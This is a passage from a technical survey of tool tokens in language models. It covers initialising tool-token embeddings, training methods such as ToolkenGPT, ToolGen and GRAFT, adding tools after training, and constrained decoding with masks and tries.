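Average pooling did better than max pooling on VirtualHome, by 72% to 66% with the 13B model and 76% to 74% with the 70B model. Li and colleagues conclude from KAMEL that average pooling also copes better as the number of tools grows. Their 13B results mostly support this, but their 70B results do not. With 100 or 234 tools, max pooling did better in four of six comparisons, for example by 32.2% to 23.6%. Two of their tables also list the same KAMEL accuracies under penalties that differ a hundredfold, except for one value, which is 48.8% in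 one table and 18.8% in the other. Average pooling is a reasonable default, but this evidence for it is modest.

### Evidence from new words

Most research on starting vectors is about adding words to a model's vocabulary, usually for languages whose text the original vocabulary splits into many small pieces. The problem is much the same as for tool tokens, and the comparisons are larger. Joshi and colleagues at Nvidia added 25,600 Hindi tokens to a model with 30 billion weights and compared more than 20 ways of setting the starting vectors. The table shows the loss (the logarithm of perplexity), where lower is better.

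| Starting vector | Loss before training | Loss after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole vocabulary | 13.35 | 5.53 |
| Average of the existing Hindi tokens | 10.88 | 4.74 |
| Weighted average of similar tokens, found with another model | 8.10 | 3.22 |
| Copy of the longest piece | 8.22 | 3.28 |
| Average of the pieces | 7.50 | 2.81 |
| Average of the pieces, input vectors lengthened | 7.37 | 2.75 |
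| Average of the pieces, input and output vectors lengthened | 17.62 | 2.91 |
| Best combination | 7.26 | 2.72 |

Averaging the pieces accounts for most of the improvement over the library's default, and the refinements add little. One refinement lengthens the averaged vector, which is too short because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out. In the get_weather example, the vectors for the three pieces have an average length of about 3.0, but their average has a length of only 2.4. Lengthening the input vectors to match existing Hindi tokens helps slightly. Doing the same to the output vectors more than doubles the loss before training, probably because it inflates the logits. The best combination lengthens only the input vectors and gives longer pieces more weight in the output vectors.

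Loss before training was a poor predictor of loss after it. Using a small neural network to predict the new vectors gave a higher initial loss than averaging the vectors of existing Hindi tokens (12.20 against 10.88), but a lower loss after 50 steps (3.66 against 4.74). Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend a short trial run to choose between initialisations.

Good initialisation mainly saves training time. After 500 steps, the model with the best initialisation scored 57.0% on a Hindi knowledge test, and the one with the default initialisation scored 32.0%. After 3,500 steps, the scores were 62.8% and 56.4%. Longer training therefore narrowed the gap from 25 points to about 6, though the model with the default initialisation may never catch up completely.

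*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to initialise a new token in 14 languages. Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces worked best for languages in the Latin alphabet. For most of the others, a method that uses the model's hidden states did better, in several cases by around 20 points. It runs a word through the model, finds the earliest layer at which the model has combined the pieces into a whole word, and converts the hidden state there into a starting vector. The method did poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support. It might also do poorly on tool names that are abbreviations or internal codes the model has rarely seen.

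*Token Distillation* (2025) explains why an average can miss the meaning of a word. "Palatable" splits into "pal", "at" and "able", none of which has much to do with taste. The model forms the meaning only when its layers combine the pieces. The method therefore adjusts a new input vector until the model's hidden states match those it produces after reading the original pieces. This gave better results than initialisation methods that need no training. But it sets only the input vector, so it would not help a ToolkenGPT-style token, which has only an output vector.

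Some new tokens, such as the codes that groups of tools share in ToolWeaver, have no name to average. Recommendation systems use similar codes for products or job candidates. In *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning does not fully separate such codes when they start at the average of the whole vocabulary. They instead freeze the model and first train only the new vectors to match items' descriptions to their codes and codes to descriptions.

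On recruitment data, this raised the precision of the top five results by 21.6% relative to the average start, while adding language tasks during fine-tuning raised it by only 6.4%. On a public clothing-rental dataset, the share of relevant items found in the top 20 rose by 26%, but NDCG@5 fell by 5%. The new method included 16,000 more training steps than the baseline, so better starting vectors may not explain the whole gain. Chen and colleagues also did not compare the method with averaging the pieces of a name, which remains the obvious option for single-tool tokens.

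These studies suggest that averaging the embeddings of the tokens in a tool's name is a sensible way to initialise its tool token and takes little compute, but they don't show how much it would help. A Hindi word keeps its meaning when it becomes one token, and the model has already read that word in pieces many times, whereas a tool's name only partly indicates what the tool does. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) calls structured starts "no substitute for the contextual learning that occurs during fine-tuning", and this probably applies even more to tools.

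### Starting vectors and invented names

A tool token's starting vector affects which tool the model chooses and how quickly the model learns, but it cannot rule out nonexistent names. If a developer gave every tool a random vector, skipped training and applied a mask that allowed only the tokens of tools in the pool, the model would choose almost arbitrarily, but its nonexistent-tool rate would be 0%. Without the mask, the model could still spell out a nonexistent name such as get_forecast as text, even with excellent vectors.

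A good starting vector might make calls to nonexistent tools rarer by raising the logit of the right tool token early in training. No study appears to have isolated this effect. Li and colleagues measure how often the model completes the task. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of setting up and training tool tokens, which differ in the form of the tokens, the instructions and the training, but not in the starting vectors. Gao and colleagues report that GRAFT produced no invented tool names, but they tested only one initialisation and credit the result to later training and to restricting the output to tool tokens.

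## Training the model to use the tokens, and adding tools later

A good starting vector places get_weather near words about weather, but the model still has to learn which requests need the tool. ToolkenGPT trains only the vectors of the tool tokens, while ToolGen trains every weight in the model. GRAFT also trains the model on the order of tools and corrects the plans that the model itself produces.

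All three start from the same loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so a correct token with a probability of 84% adds 0.17, and one with 4% adds 3.2.

### Training only the tool vectors

Hao and colleagues start with text that already contains a tool's result, such as "the area is 256 square feet". The model reads the number as "2", "5" and "6". In a second copy of the text, which serves as the target, the token for the squaring function replaces "2". A marker meaning "ignore" replaces "5" and "6", because in real use the program fills in the result. The loss for one example is

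$$\mathcal{L}(W_\tau) = -\sum_{i:\; t'_i \neq \text{ignore}} \log P(t'_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $t_{<i}$ is the original text before position $i$ and $t'_i$ is the target at that position. Only the weights in the tool rows $W_\tau$ change.

The effect on a single row follows from the softmax formula. If $h$ is the hidden state and $p$ is the tool's current probability, a plain training step of size $\eta$ changes the tool's row $w$ as follows:

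$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - p)\,h$$

where $y$ is 1 if the tool is the correct target and 0 if it isn't. In the earlier toy example, the hidden state and the row for get_weather were both (2, 1), and the tool had a probability of 84%. If the tool is correct and $\eta$ is 1, the row moves to about (2.3, 1.2) and the probability rises to 92%. Where an ordinary word is correct, the row moves away from the hidden state, so the model also learns when not to call the tool.

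This kind of training takes little computation and memory because the tool rows come after all the layers. The software never has to trace an error back through the model, so training takes about as much memory as running it. Hao and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a common, less demanding form of fine-tuning that trains small extra matrices inside the layers, using LLaMA-7B and the 13 maths functions of FuncQA. Training the tool rows took 2 minutes on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, while LoRA took 40 minutes on eight A100s, which are much more powerful data-centre cards.

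LoRA was slightly more accurate than ToolkenGPT. It answered 62% of one-step questions and 7% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 55% and 6% for ToolkenGPT. That is a difference of about five one-step questions and at most one multi-step question. ReAct, which needs no training, answered 40% and 3% correctly.

ToolkenGPT also uses a separate prompt to write arguments, which could explain part of its lead over ReAct. Hao and colleagues therefore gave ReAct the same kind of prompt on a larger LLaMA model. ReAct's score on one-step questions rose only from 57% to 60%, while ToolkenGPT scored 73%, so most of the lead seems to come from the trained rows.

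The number and kind of training examples greatly affect accuracy. The table shows accuracy on KAMEL, the set of factual questions about Wikidata, with 30 tools. The real examples come from the dataset's own training questions, and ChatGPT wrote the synthetic ones from descriptions of the tools.

| Examples per tool | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 56% |
| 20 | 46% | 90% |
| 40 | 52% | 95% |

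Training on ten real examples per tool worked better than training on 40 synthetic ones. Hao and colleagues found few obvious mistakes in the synthetic text and suspect that its style was the problem. A typical synthetic example is a statement about who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2020, whereas the test consists of direct questions, such as who won a particular football cup. A developer who has only a tool's documentation can still train a usable token, but it will probably be much less reliable than one trained on real requests.

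Training examples can also teach things that a tool's name doesn't make clear. In the household simulator VirtualHome, the action "sit" means "sit on", and the simulator doesn't allow anyone to sit on a desk. In a task that included sitting at a desk, the prompt-based methods all planned to sit on the desk, while ToolkenGPT, which had been trained on 247 other tasks, planned to sit on the chair.

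### Training the whole model

A single row can do only so much, because the hidden state it multiplies comes from a model that has never learned about the tools. Wang and colleagues therefore train all the weights, in three stages. In description training, the model reads a tool's documentation and has to produce its token. In query training, it reads a user's request and has to produce the token of each relevant tool. The two losses are

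$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{description}} = -\sum_{d} \log p(a_d \mid \text{doc}_d) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{query}} = -\sum_{q}\sum_{d \in D_q} \log p(a_d \mid q)$$

where $a_d$ is the token for tool $d$, $\text{doc}_d$ is its documentation and $D_q$ is the set of tools relevant to request $q$.

The last stage, trajectory training, uses records of whole tasks, from the request through several tool calls to the answer. Wang and colleagues adapted these from ToolBench by removing the list of available tools from the prompt, replacing every tool name with its token, and splitting each step into three turns in which the model writes a thought, then a tool token, then the arguments. The loss is the usual $-\sum_j \log p(s_j \mid q, s_{<j})$, where $s_j$ is the $j$-th token the model should produce. The three stages use about 50,000 descriptions, 490,000 pairs of requests and tools, and 183,000 trajectories.

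The researchers tested what each early stage contributes by leaving it out and measuring retrieval before trajectory training. The table shows NDCG@1, which scores the top-ranked tool.

| Training | I1 | I2 | I3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and queries | 87.67 | 83.46 | 79.00 |
| Queries only | 84.00 | 82.21 | 77.00 |
| Descriptions only | 10.17 | 5.52 | 3.00 |

A model trained only to match documentation to tool tokens is almost useless at matching requests to them, plausibly because people rarely phrase requests the way documentation does. For example, someone who wants to know how many people watched a clip may never use the words "get video details".

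On whole tasks, however, leaving out either query training or description training did not lower the completion rate for new requests involving tools the model had met in training. The full method completed 51.8% of solvable tasks, compared with 52.4% without query training and 53.7% without description training. Trajectories also begin with a request, so the model can learn the same connection from them. But on requests for tools or categories missing from the later training data, leaving out query training lowered the rate from 52.7% to 42.8%.

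Description training seems to help mainly when example requests are scarce. With 10% of the query data, it raised the completion rate on unseen tools from 36.6% to 41.0%. With half or all of the data, it added less than one percentage point. Wang and colleagues point out that half a million pairs probably cover most of the 47,000 tools, which leaves little for the documentation to add.

Results from a newer system trained on less data fit this explanation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TInR*, trained tool tokens with 2,552 requests covering 2,467 tools, or about one request per tool. Their full method got every detail of the required calls right for 61.3% of 765 test requests. Without description training, the figure fell to 45.5%.

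*TInR* also trains the model in the opposite direction, to produce a tool's documentation from its token. Hathidara and colleagues train some of their models this way too, and expect it to make the token's vector harder to overwrite in later training. They also try multiple-choice questions in which the model must pick the right token from those of several similar tools.

The evidence for the reversed exercise is weak. When the exercise was left out, the share of correct requests in *TInR* fell from 61.3% to 59.7%, a difference of 12 requests. The five scores for the version without the exercise are also identical to the five that Xu, Li and colleagues list elsewhere for ToolGen, which may be a copying error.

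The final stage of *TInR* uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and learns from a score instead of copying a fixed example. Part of the score is the overlap between the tools it chose and the correct ones. If the correct tools are A and B and the model chooses A and C, the overlap is one tool out of three, or 0.33. This stage raised accuracy from 59.6% to 61.3%.

### Loss of general ability

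ToolGen lost much of its general ability when it was trained only on tool data. The table shows the extent of the loss on the six tests, with the approximate score for guessing in the last column.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | ToolGen | ToolGen with general instructions | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, hard | 50.34 | 20.14 | 51.62 | 25 |
| Science questions, easy | 80.09 | 33.88 | 82.49 | 25 |
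| Everyday knowledge | 69.37 | 19.66 | 78.79 | 20 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 60.13 | 31.61 | 56.33 | 25 |
| Working out what a word refers to | 73.32 | 54.62 | 73.16 | 50 |
| School maths | 49.28 | 1.74 | 62.02 | 0 |
| Average | 63.76 | 26.94 | 67.40 | 24 |

With general instructions mixed into every stage, the model's average score ended up higher than the original model's. General instructions would probably also have improved a model without tools, especially in maths, so this doesn't prove that the tool training had become harmless. A fair test would compare the tool-trained model with one trained on the same instructions alone. The score for choosing how a text continues remained about four points below the original model's.

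The mixture did not harm tool use, and the completion rate on new requests rose from 53.3% to 58.8%. When Wang and colleagues compared answers by hand, they found the mixed model better at summarizing the results for the user. Its higher scores may therefore come more from clearer final answers than from better tool choices.

ToolkenGPT avoids the problem because it never changes the model's own weights. Deleting the tool rows restores the original model exactly. While the rows are in place, the only risk to ordinary text is that a tool token lowers the probability of the right word.

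### Training on the order of tools

Many tasks need several tools in the right order. One request in GRAFT's data is to extract the sound from a video, raise its pitch and make a colourful picture of the result. The correct plan is Video_to_Audio, Voice_Changer, Audio_to_Image, Image_Colorizer. Gao and colleagues train models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights to write such plans as a sequence of tool tokens, without arguments. They use LoRA rather than training every weight.

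Their training begins with single steps. The data break each request into subtasks, and the model learns to produce the token for each one, such as Video_to_Audio for "Extract the audio track from the input video":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{subtask}} = -\sum_{k} \log p(z_k \mid s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is a subtask and $z_k$ is the token of the tool that performs it. A tool's documentation is the same for every task, so these pairs show the model how people use the tool in practice.

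Next, the model learns which tool may follow which. This information comes from a map with an arrow from one tool to another wherever the second can use what the first produces. Gao and colleagues draw random paths from the map, feed the tool tokens to the model, and take the hidden state $h_r$ at each token from the model's second-to-last layer. Each candidate successor $j$, with vector $e_j$, then gets a score:

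$$s_{rj} = \frac{\cos(W_h h_r,\; W_e e_j)}{\gamma}$$

The matrices $W_h$ and $W_e$ are learned in training. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\gamma$, set to 0.1, sharpens the differences. The loss applies softmax to the candidates' scores and averages over all valid successors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}} = -\frac{1}{|N_r|}\sum_{j \in N_r} \log \frac{e^{s_{rj}}}{\sum_{k \in C_r} e^{s_{rk}}}$$

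where $N_r$ contains the valid successors and $C_r$ contains these plus a sample of wrong ones. Suppose that, after Video_to_Audio, the cosine is 0.9 for Voice_Changer and 0.5 for Image_Colorizer. The scores are then 9 and 5, and if these are the only candidates, softmax gives them 98% and 2%. The wrong candidates include tools whose arrows point the other way, so the model has to learn the direction as well as the connection.

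The model then practises whole plans. It reads a request $q$ and learns to produce the correct tokens one after another, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} = -\sum_{k} \log p(z_k \mid q, z_{<k})$$

This has a known weakness called exposure bias. During training, each prediction follows a correct beginning, but in use the model continues from its own output. If it starts the sound task with the wrong tool, it is in a situation that training did not cover, and further mistakes become more likely.

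Gao and colleagues address this with distillation, in which one model learns to match the probabilities of another. They make two copies of the trained model. The student sees only the request and writes its own plan, mistakes included. The teacher, whose weights no longer change, also sees the subtasks and the correct plan. At each step of the student's plan, both copies give probabilities for the next tool, and the loss measures how far apart they are:

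$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{a} p^S_k(a) \log \frac{p^S_k(a)}{p^T_k(a)}$$

Here $K$ is the length of the student's plan, and $p^S_k(a)$ and $p^T_k(a)$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token $a$, which is either a tool token or the end of the plan. If the student gives a wrong tool 60% and the right one 40%, and the teacher gives them 10% and 90%, the step adds 0.75. If the student moves to 20% and 80%, the step adds 0.04. Training in this stage minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}$. The researchers compare different values of $\lambda$ on only one dataset, where results improved as $\lambda$ rose to 0.7 and then got worse.

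The ablation uses Llama-3.2-3B and two datasets with 500 test requests each. The table shows the percentage of plans that exactly match the correct plan and the share of steps that the map allows.

| Version | HuggingFace: exact | Allowed steps | Multimedia: exact | Allowed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 62.40 | 0.99 | 74.80 | 0.99 |
| No training on tool order | 60.25 | 0.96 | 72.90 | 0.94 |
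| No subtasks for the teacher | 61.90 | 0.98 | 73.23 | 0.96 |
| No subtask training | 62.14 | 0.99 | 74.10 | 0.98 |

Training on tool order accounts for about ten plans in each dataset. Subtask training accounts for one plan in the first and three or four in the second, too few to be sure it helps. Gao and colleagues report that removing distillation caused the largest drop. On the HuggingFace data, the average number of correct tools before the first mistake fell from 2.62 to 2.41.

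These gains require data that many developers won't have. Someone must split every training request into subtasks and record which tools can follow which. The HuggingFace data has 225 such links among 23 tools, and GRAFT's selection of 612 ToolBench tools has 3,140.

### Adding a tool after training

Collections of tools change constantly, and each new tool needs its own token. With ToolkenGPT, the developer adds a row to the matrix of tool embeddings and trains it on examples of the new tool. Hao and colleagues call this "plug-and-play" but point out that it doesn't let the model use a tool without examples. The new token also competes with the existing ones for probability, since all of them share one softmax.

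*TokMem* (2025) tests adding tools over time, in five rounds of ten. It also keeps the model frozen and stores each procedure in one trained token. Performance on earlier tools declined only mildly, mostly because the model had more tools to choose from. Ordinary fine-tuning caused sharp drops on earlier tools, even though each round's training data included some old examples.

*TokMem* partly solves this by keeping the lengths of old and new vectors similar. A logit depends on a row's length as well as its direction. If the row for get_weather grew from (2, 1) to (4, 2), its logit in the toy example would double from 5 to 10, and get_weather would have the highest logit even in many situations that suit another tool better.

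ToolGen is less flexible. Wang and colleagues say it can handle small changes to a tool, such as a new parameter, because the program fetches the current documentation after the model chooses the token. They acknowledge that it needs more training to use a new tool, or one whose purpose has changed substantially. They suggest adapting methods from document search, which has the same problem, but leave this for future work.

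*TInR* tests both kinds of change. For small updates, Xu, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 alter the names or descriptions of tools and parameters. The share of correct requests fell only from 61.3% to 58.3%, which supports the claim about small changes.

To test adding new tools, they split their test requests into two groups and trained a model on the first. It got 60.6% right on that group and 15.5% on the other. They then added tokens for the missing tools and trained on the second group, along with 50 examples from the first to limit forgetting. Accuracy rose to about 60% on the new group and fell to 58.3% on the old one. This suggests that modest retraining is enough to add tools, but both groups came from the test set. If the same requests were used for both training and testing, the figures would partly measure memorisation.

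### Tools known only from their documentation

A developer who adds a tool usually has its documentation long before any record of people using it. ToolGen's experiments come close to this situation, because description training covers every tool while the later stages cover fewer. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues limited query training to I1 requests and then tested the model on I2 and I3 requests. NDCG@1 was 40.9 on I2 and 33.0 on I3 with description training, compared with 11.3 and 12.0 without it. Documentation therefore helps, but even the higher scores are less than half of what the model reaches after training on all three groups.

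The researchers also compared ToolGen on whole tasks with ToolLlama, a Llama-3 model trained on the same benchmark. ToolLlama has no tool tokens and instead reads tool descriptions that a separate search system puts into its prompt. The table shows the percentage of solvable tasks completed when a request needs tools missing from the later training.

| Requests | ToolGen | ToolLlama |
|---|---|---|
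| One tool, unseen | 56.54 | 57.70 |
| One tool, unseen category | 49.46 | 61.76 |
| Several tools, unseen category | 51.96 | 45.43 |
| Average | 52.66 | 54.96 |

The order was reversed on new requests for familiar tools, where ToolGen's completion rate was 53.3% and ToolLlama's was 51.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that ToolGen generalises less well. The completion rates only weakly support this, since ToolGen leads in one of the three groups. Answer quality supports it more clearly. A judge preferred ToolGen's answers to those of GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, in 39.5% of cases, and preferred ToolLlama's to those of GPT-3.5 in 48.3%.

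All these figures depend heavily on the evaluation. When Fang and colleagues retested the published ToolGen model with a newer judge, it completed 45.4% of tasks with one unseen tool, 11 points lower than in the original paper. On tasks with one tool from an unseen category, it completed 55.6%, 6 points higher than in the original. Their own system, ToolWeaver, completed 54.9% of the first group and 57.4% of the second. Its shared codes may help with unseen tools because training on one tool also trains the codes of related tools, but the gain in the second group is small.

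The results in *TInR* suggest that systems with tool tokens lose more accuracy on unseen tools than a system that searches for tool descriptions and puts them into the prompt, but can still be more accurate. ToolGen got 71.9% of requests right with tools from the training requests and 55.9% with other tools. The search-based system got 61.1% and 51.7%.

### Finding new tools by search

In *LoSemB*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that methods based on tool tokens become "completely ineffective" for unseen tools unless developers retrain the whole model. That is true of a tool that has no token, but ToolGen's results show that the claim is too strong for tools whose documentation was part of the training. ToolkenGPT can also add a row for a new tool without retraining the model. The experiments in *LoSemB* don't include a tool-token method, so they don't measure the difference between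 the two approaches.

*LoSemB* is a search system that turns requests and tools into vectors and looks for close matches. A vector made only from a new tool's description often lies in the wrong place. In one of their examples, a request for alcohol-free cocktails led to a general recipe tool instead of an unseen tool for cocktails. The method corrects the new tool's vector with information from familiar tools:

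$$e_{\text{new}} = e_{\text{new}}^{(0)} + \sum_j w_j\, \Delta e_j$$

Here $e_{\text{new}}^{(0)}$ is the vector from the description. The correction $\Delta e_j$ is the change in a familiar tool's vector when the system accounts for which requests use it and which tools people use alongside it. The weight $w_j$ is larger if that tool often serves requests similar to an example request for the new tool. If two familiar tools have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and corrections of (4, 0) and (0, 4), the new tool's vector moves by (3, 1).

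Zhuang and colleagues tested this with 30% of the test tools missing from training. On I3 requests, the method's average score across several measures of search accuracy fell from 71.5% to 68.5%, while the score of an ordinary trained search system fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The method requires no retraining, but it needs an example request for each new tool, not just documentation.

*Chain-of-Tools* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) pursues the same goal inside the language model. It keeps the model frozen and uses the model's internal representations to choose from a large pool that can include unseen tools. This method did better than their baseline on maths and factual questions.

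In a system like ToolLlama, a search step supplies only a tool's description, and the model writes the tool's name as ordinary text. A new tool is available immediately, but the model can again misspell its name or invent another.

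## Allowing only tool tokens to be generated

Adding tool tokens doesn't remove ordinary words from the vocabulary, so the model can still write "the" or "get" where a tool's name belongs. Wang and colleagues saw ToolGen do this and added a mask that sets the probability of every non-tool token to zero when the model has to name a tool.

*TRACE* (2026), a system that selects tools for business requests, gives each tool a token but uses no mask. In its two test domains, about 1% and 2% of outputs match no valid tool, and the program silently discards them. More training might lower these figures but cannot guarantee zero. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, make the same point about any output that must follow a formal pattern, and add that small models are the most likely to break the pattern.

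### The masked softmax

Koo and colleagues describe a general recipe for masking. Before each token, the program works out which tokens may come next and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. The model's usual sampling method then picks a token, and the program uses it to work out what may follow. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, the softmax formula becomes

$$p_i^{\text{mask}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}} & \text{if } i \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

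where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $A$ is the set of permitted tokens. Dividing each permitted token's original probability by the total for all permitted tokens gives the same result.

Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Oslo on Friday, and the model has to name one of the three tools in its pool. Only two words have logits high enough to matter.

| Token | Logit | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
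|---|---|---|---|
| get_weather | 2 | 26.6% | 66.5% |
| get_past_weather | 1 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| convert_currency | 0 | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| "the" | 2.5 | 43.9% | 0% |
| "rain" | 1.5 | 16.1% | 0% |

Without the mask, the three tools together have 40% of the probability, and greedy decoding would write "the". With the mask, it picks get_weather.

If the two words had logits of 9 and 8 instead, the tools' combined share would fall to 0.1%, but the last column wouldn't change, because the masked formula doesn't include the words' logits. A masked probability of 66.5% for get_weather could therefore correspond to an unmasked probability of 0.07%. Masked probabilities don't show how unlikely the model was to call any tool, which matters when no tool fits the request. A program can measure this by adding up the tools' unmasked probabilities before it applies the mask, since it already has the logits.

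The same effect complicates tests of what a model has learned. Hathidara and colleagues point out that a model tested with a mask only has to rank valid tools, whereas later training on whole tasks often has it generate tool tokens without a mask. They therefore run each retrieval test both ways and calculate an Internalization Score, which is the result without the mask divided by the result with it. If the right tool is among the top five for 90% of requests with the mask and 45% without it, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means the model hardly depends on the mask.

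### When the mask applies

A model needs ordinary words to explain its reasoning and fill in arguments, so the program has to turn on the mask that allows only tool tokens when a tool's name is due, then turn it off again. Turning the mask on too early interrupts the reasoning with a tool token, while a delay means the model can generate an ordinary word instead of the tool's name.

ToolGen splits each step into separate turns for the thought, the tool token and the arguments. The program starts each turn, so it is easy to determine when to apply the mask. After the thought, the program adds a short message prompting the model for an action, applies the mask while the model generates the tool token, and removes the mask before the arguments. ToolLlama, the comparison model without tool tokens, writes the thought, tool name and arguments in a single turn, so a program would have to work out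 from the text where the name starts.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a "finish" token or reaches a limit of 16 turns, which is enough for five tool calls and a final answer. For the model to choose "finish" in an action turn, the mask has to allow that token as well as the tool tokens.

GRAFT outputs a plan made up entirely of tool tokens, so Gao and colleagues restrict the vocabulary throughout, without switching. During distillation, they similarly keep only the logits of the tool tokens and the token that ends the plan, and rescale these before comparing the student with the teacher. The student thus learns to choose among the same kinds of token that it can produce in use. The drawback is that GRAFT cannot write thoughts or arguments.

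Other output formats would need different rules. *TRACE* writes its reasoning first and then a list of tool tokens in square brackets. A mask for this format could start at the opening bracket, but it would also have to allow commas and the closing bracket. In ToolkenGPT, the model can call a tool in the middle of a sentence, so there is no position where a tool name is required. A mask that allowed only tool tokens would force a call wherever the program applied it, so the model has to choose freely between words and tools first.

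### ToolGen's trie and beam search

When every tool has one token, the program only needs a list of permitted token numbers. Wang and colleagues use a more general method that also works for names made of several tokens. They store the permitted sequences in a trie, which the program builds from an empty root. For each tool, it follows the name's tokens down from the root and adds a branch wherever one is missing. The text names get_weather and get_past_weather would produce this trie:

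```
get ── _ ──┬── weather
           └── past ── _ ── weather
```

After the tokens "get" and "_", the trie branches only to "weather" and "past". The mask blocks every other token, including "forecast", which would complete the invented name get_forecast. ToolGen represents each tool as a single token, so the trie has just one level, with a branch for each of the 46,985 tools.

A model can often split a tool's text name into tokens in more than one way, for example "get_weather" into "get_" and "weather". A trie built from one split blocks the others. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) solve this in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* by building the trie from characters and working out in advance which tokens fit at each point. Tool tokens avoid the problem because the program accepts only one token for each tool.

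Beam search uses the trie to produce a ranked list of tools. It keeps a set of partial token sequences, called beams, and records each beam's position in the trie. At each step, the model calculates logits for the next token of every beam, and the program masks all tokens that have no branch at that beam's position. The program then keeps the highest-scoring candidates across all beams and moves each one level down the trie. A beam that reaches the end token is complete and leaves the search. When each tool has a single token, one step is enough to identify the tools. In the example with three tools, a search with two beams returns get_weather followed by get_past_weather.

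Wang and colleagues also measured ToolGen's retrieval without the mask. None of the nine NDCG scores changed by more than 0.13 points, so the trained model ranked tools well on its own. They consider the mask more important for whole tasks, where a single invalid name can stop a call.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that masking works with any decoding method, including greedy decoding, so a mask doesn't require beam search. *TRACE* leaves out both to save time, but with one token per tool it could probably add a mask and still save most of that time.

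### Single tokens keep the model's own preferences

In the example with three tools, get_weather is e, or about 2.7, times as likely as get_past_weather both before and after masking. The mask divides every tool's probability by the same total, so it cannot change their order or the ratios between them. *AdapTrack* (2025) treats this as the goal of constrained decoding in general. For any two valid outputs $s$ and $s'$, the constrained probabilities should satisfy

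$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{valid})}{P(s' \mid \text{valid})} = \frac{P(s)}{P(s')}$$

When each tool has a single token, masking all other tokens gives the exact probability that the model would choose each tool, given that it chooses one at all.

Masking a longer name one token at a time can break this rule. Suppose the pool contains two tools with text names, get_weather_history and fetch_forecast, and the user again asks about rain on Friday. The model gives "get" a probability of 0.6 and "fetch" a probability of 0.4. It favors "get" mainly because it is likely to continue with the invented name get_forecast. The chance of completing a real name is 0.1 after "get" but 0.9 after "fetch".

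| Tool | First piece | Rest of the name | Whole name | True share | Share under stepwise masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| get_weather_history | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| fetch_forecast | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

The true shares come from dividing each whole-name probability by their total, 0.42. Stepwise masking gives a different result because it does not change the probabilities of the two first pieces, both of which can begin a real tool's name. Once the model has written "get", the mask forces it to finish with the only name available, however improbable that name was. The choice changes from the forecast to the historical records because the mask has, in effect, turned the beginning of an invented name into a call to a real but unsuitable tool.

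Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, analyse this distortion for outputs that must follow a grammar, meaning a set of rules for what counts as valid. They show that the correct probability of the next token has two factors:

$$Q(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \propto P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \cdot c(w_{\le i})$$

Here $w_{<i}$ is the text so far, $P$ is the model's ordinary probability for the next token $w_i$, and $c$ is the probability that the model would produce a valid output if it continued freely. In the example, $c$ is 0.1 after "get" and 0.9 after "fetch". Ordinary masking approximates $c$ as 1 when a valid ending exists and as 0 when none does. When each tool has a single token, that token completes the name, so $c$ is 1 for every tool and the approximation is exact.

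The distortion can be large. Park and colleagues prompted Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and its output ended in 1 about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%, because the model often began with 0 and the mask then forced every remaining digit to be 0.

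*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates probabilities under the same grammar for a model that assigns equal probability to all strings. There are 17 valid strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. Stepwise masking gives 00000 a probability of 50%, because the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and 00000 is the only valid string that starts with 0.

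Beam search can sometimes avoid such errors. In the tool example, it would find fetch_forecast if it kept both beginnings and ranked the complete names by their original probabilities, 0.36 and 0.06. But if it rescaled the probabilities after every mask, the forced endings would get a probability of 100% and the wrong tool would still come first.

Exact correction is usually impractical because $c$ depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues estimate $c$ by generating repeatedly and recording how much probability the mask removed after each beginning. Their estimates converge on the correct values, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), this can take thousands of samples even to begin. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict $c$. They let the language model write 1,000 outputs without a mask, note which are valid, and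 train the small model to recognise beginnings that lead to valid outputs. On their test grammars, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, measured by KL divergence, and took at most 25% longer. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask already in place, using rewards for complete outputs.

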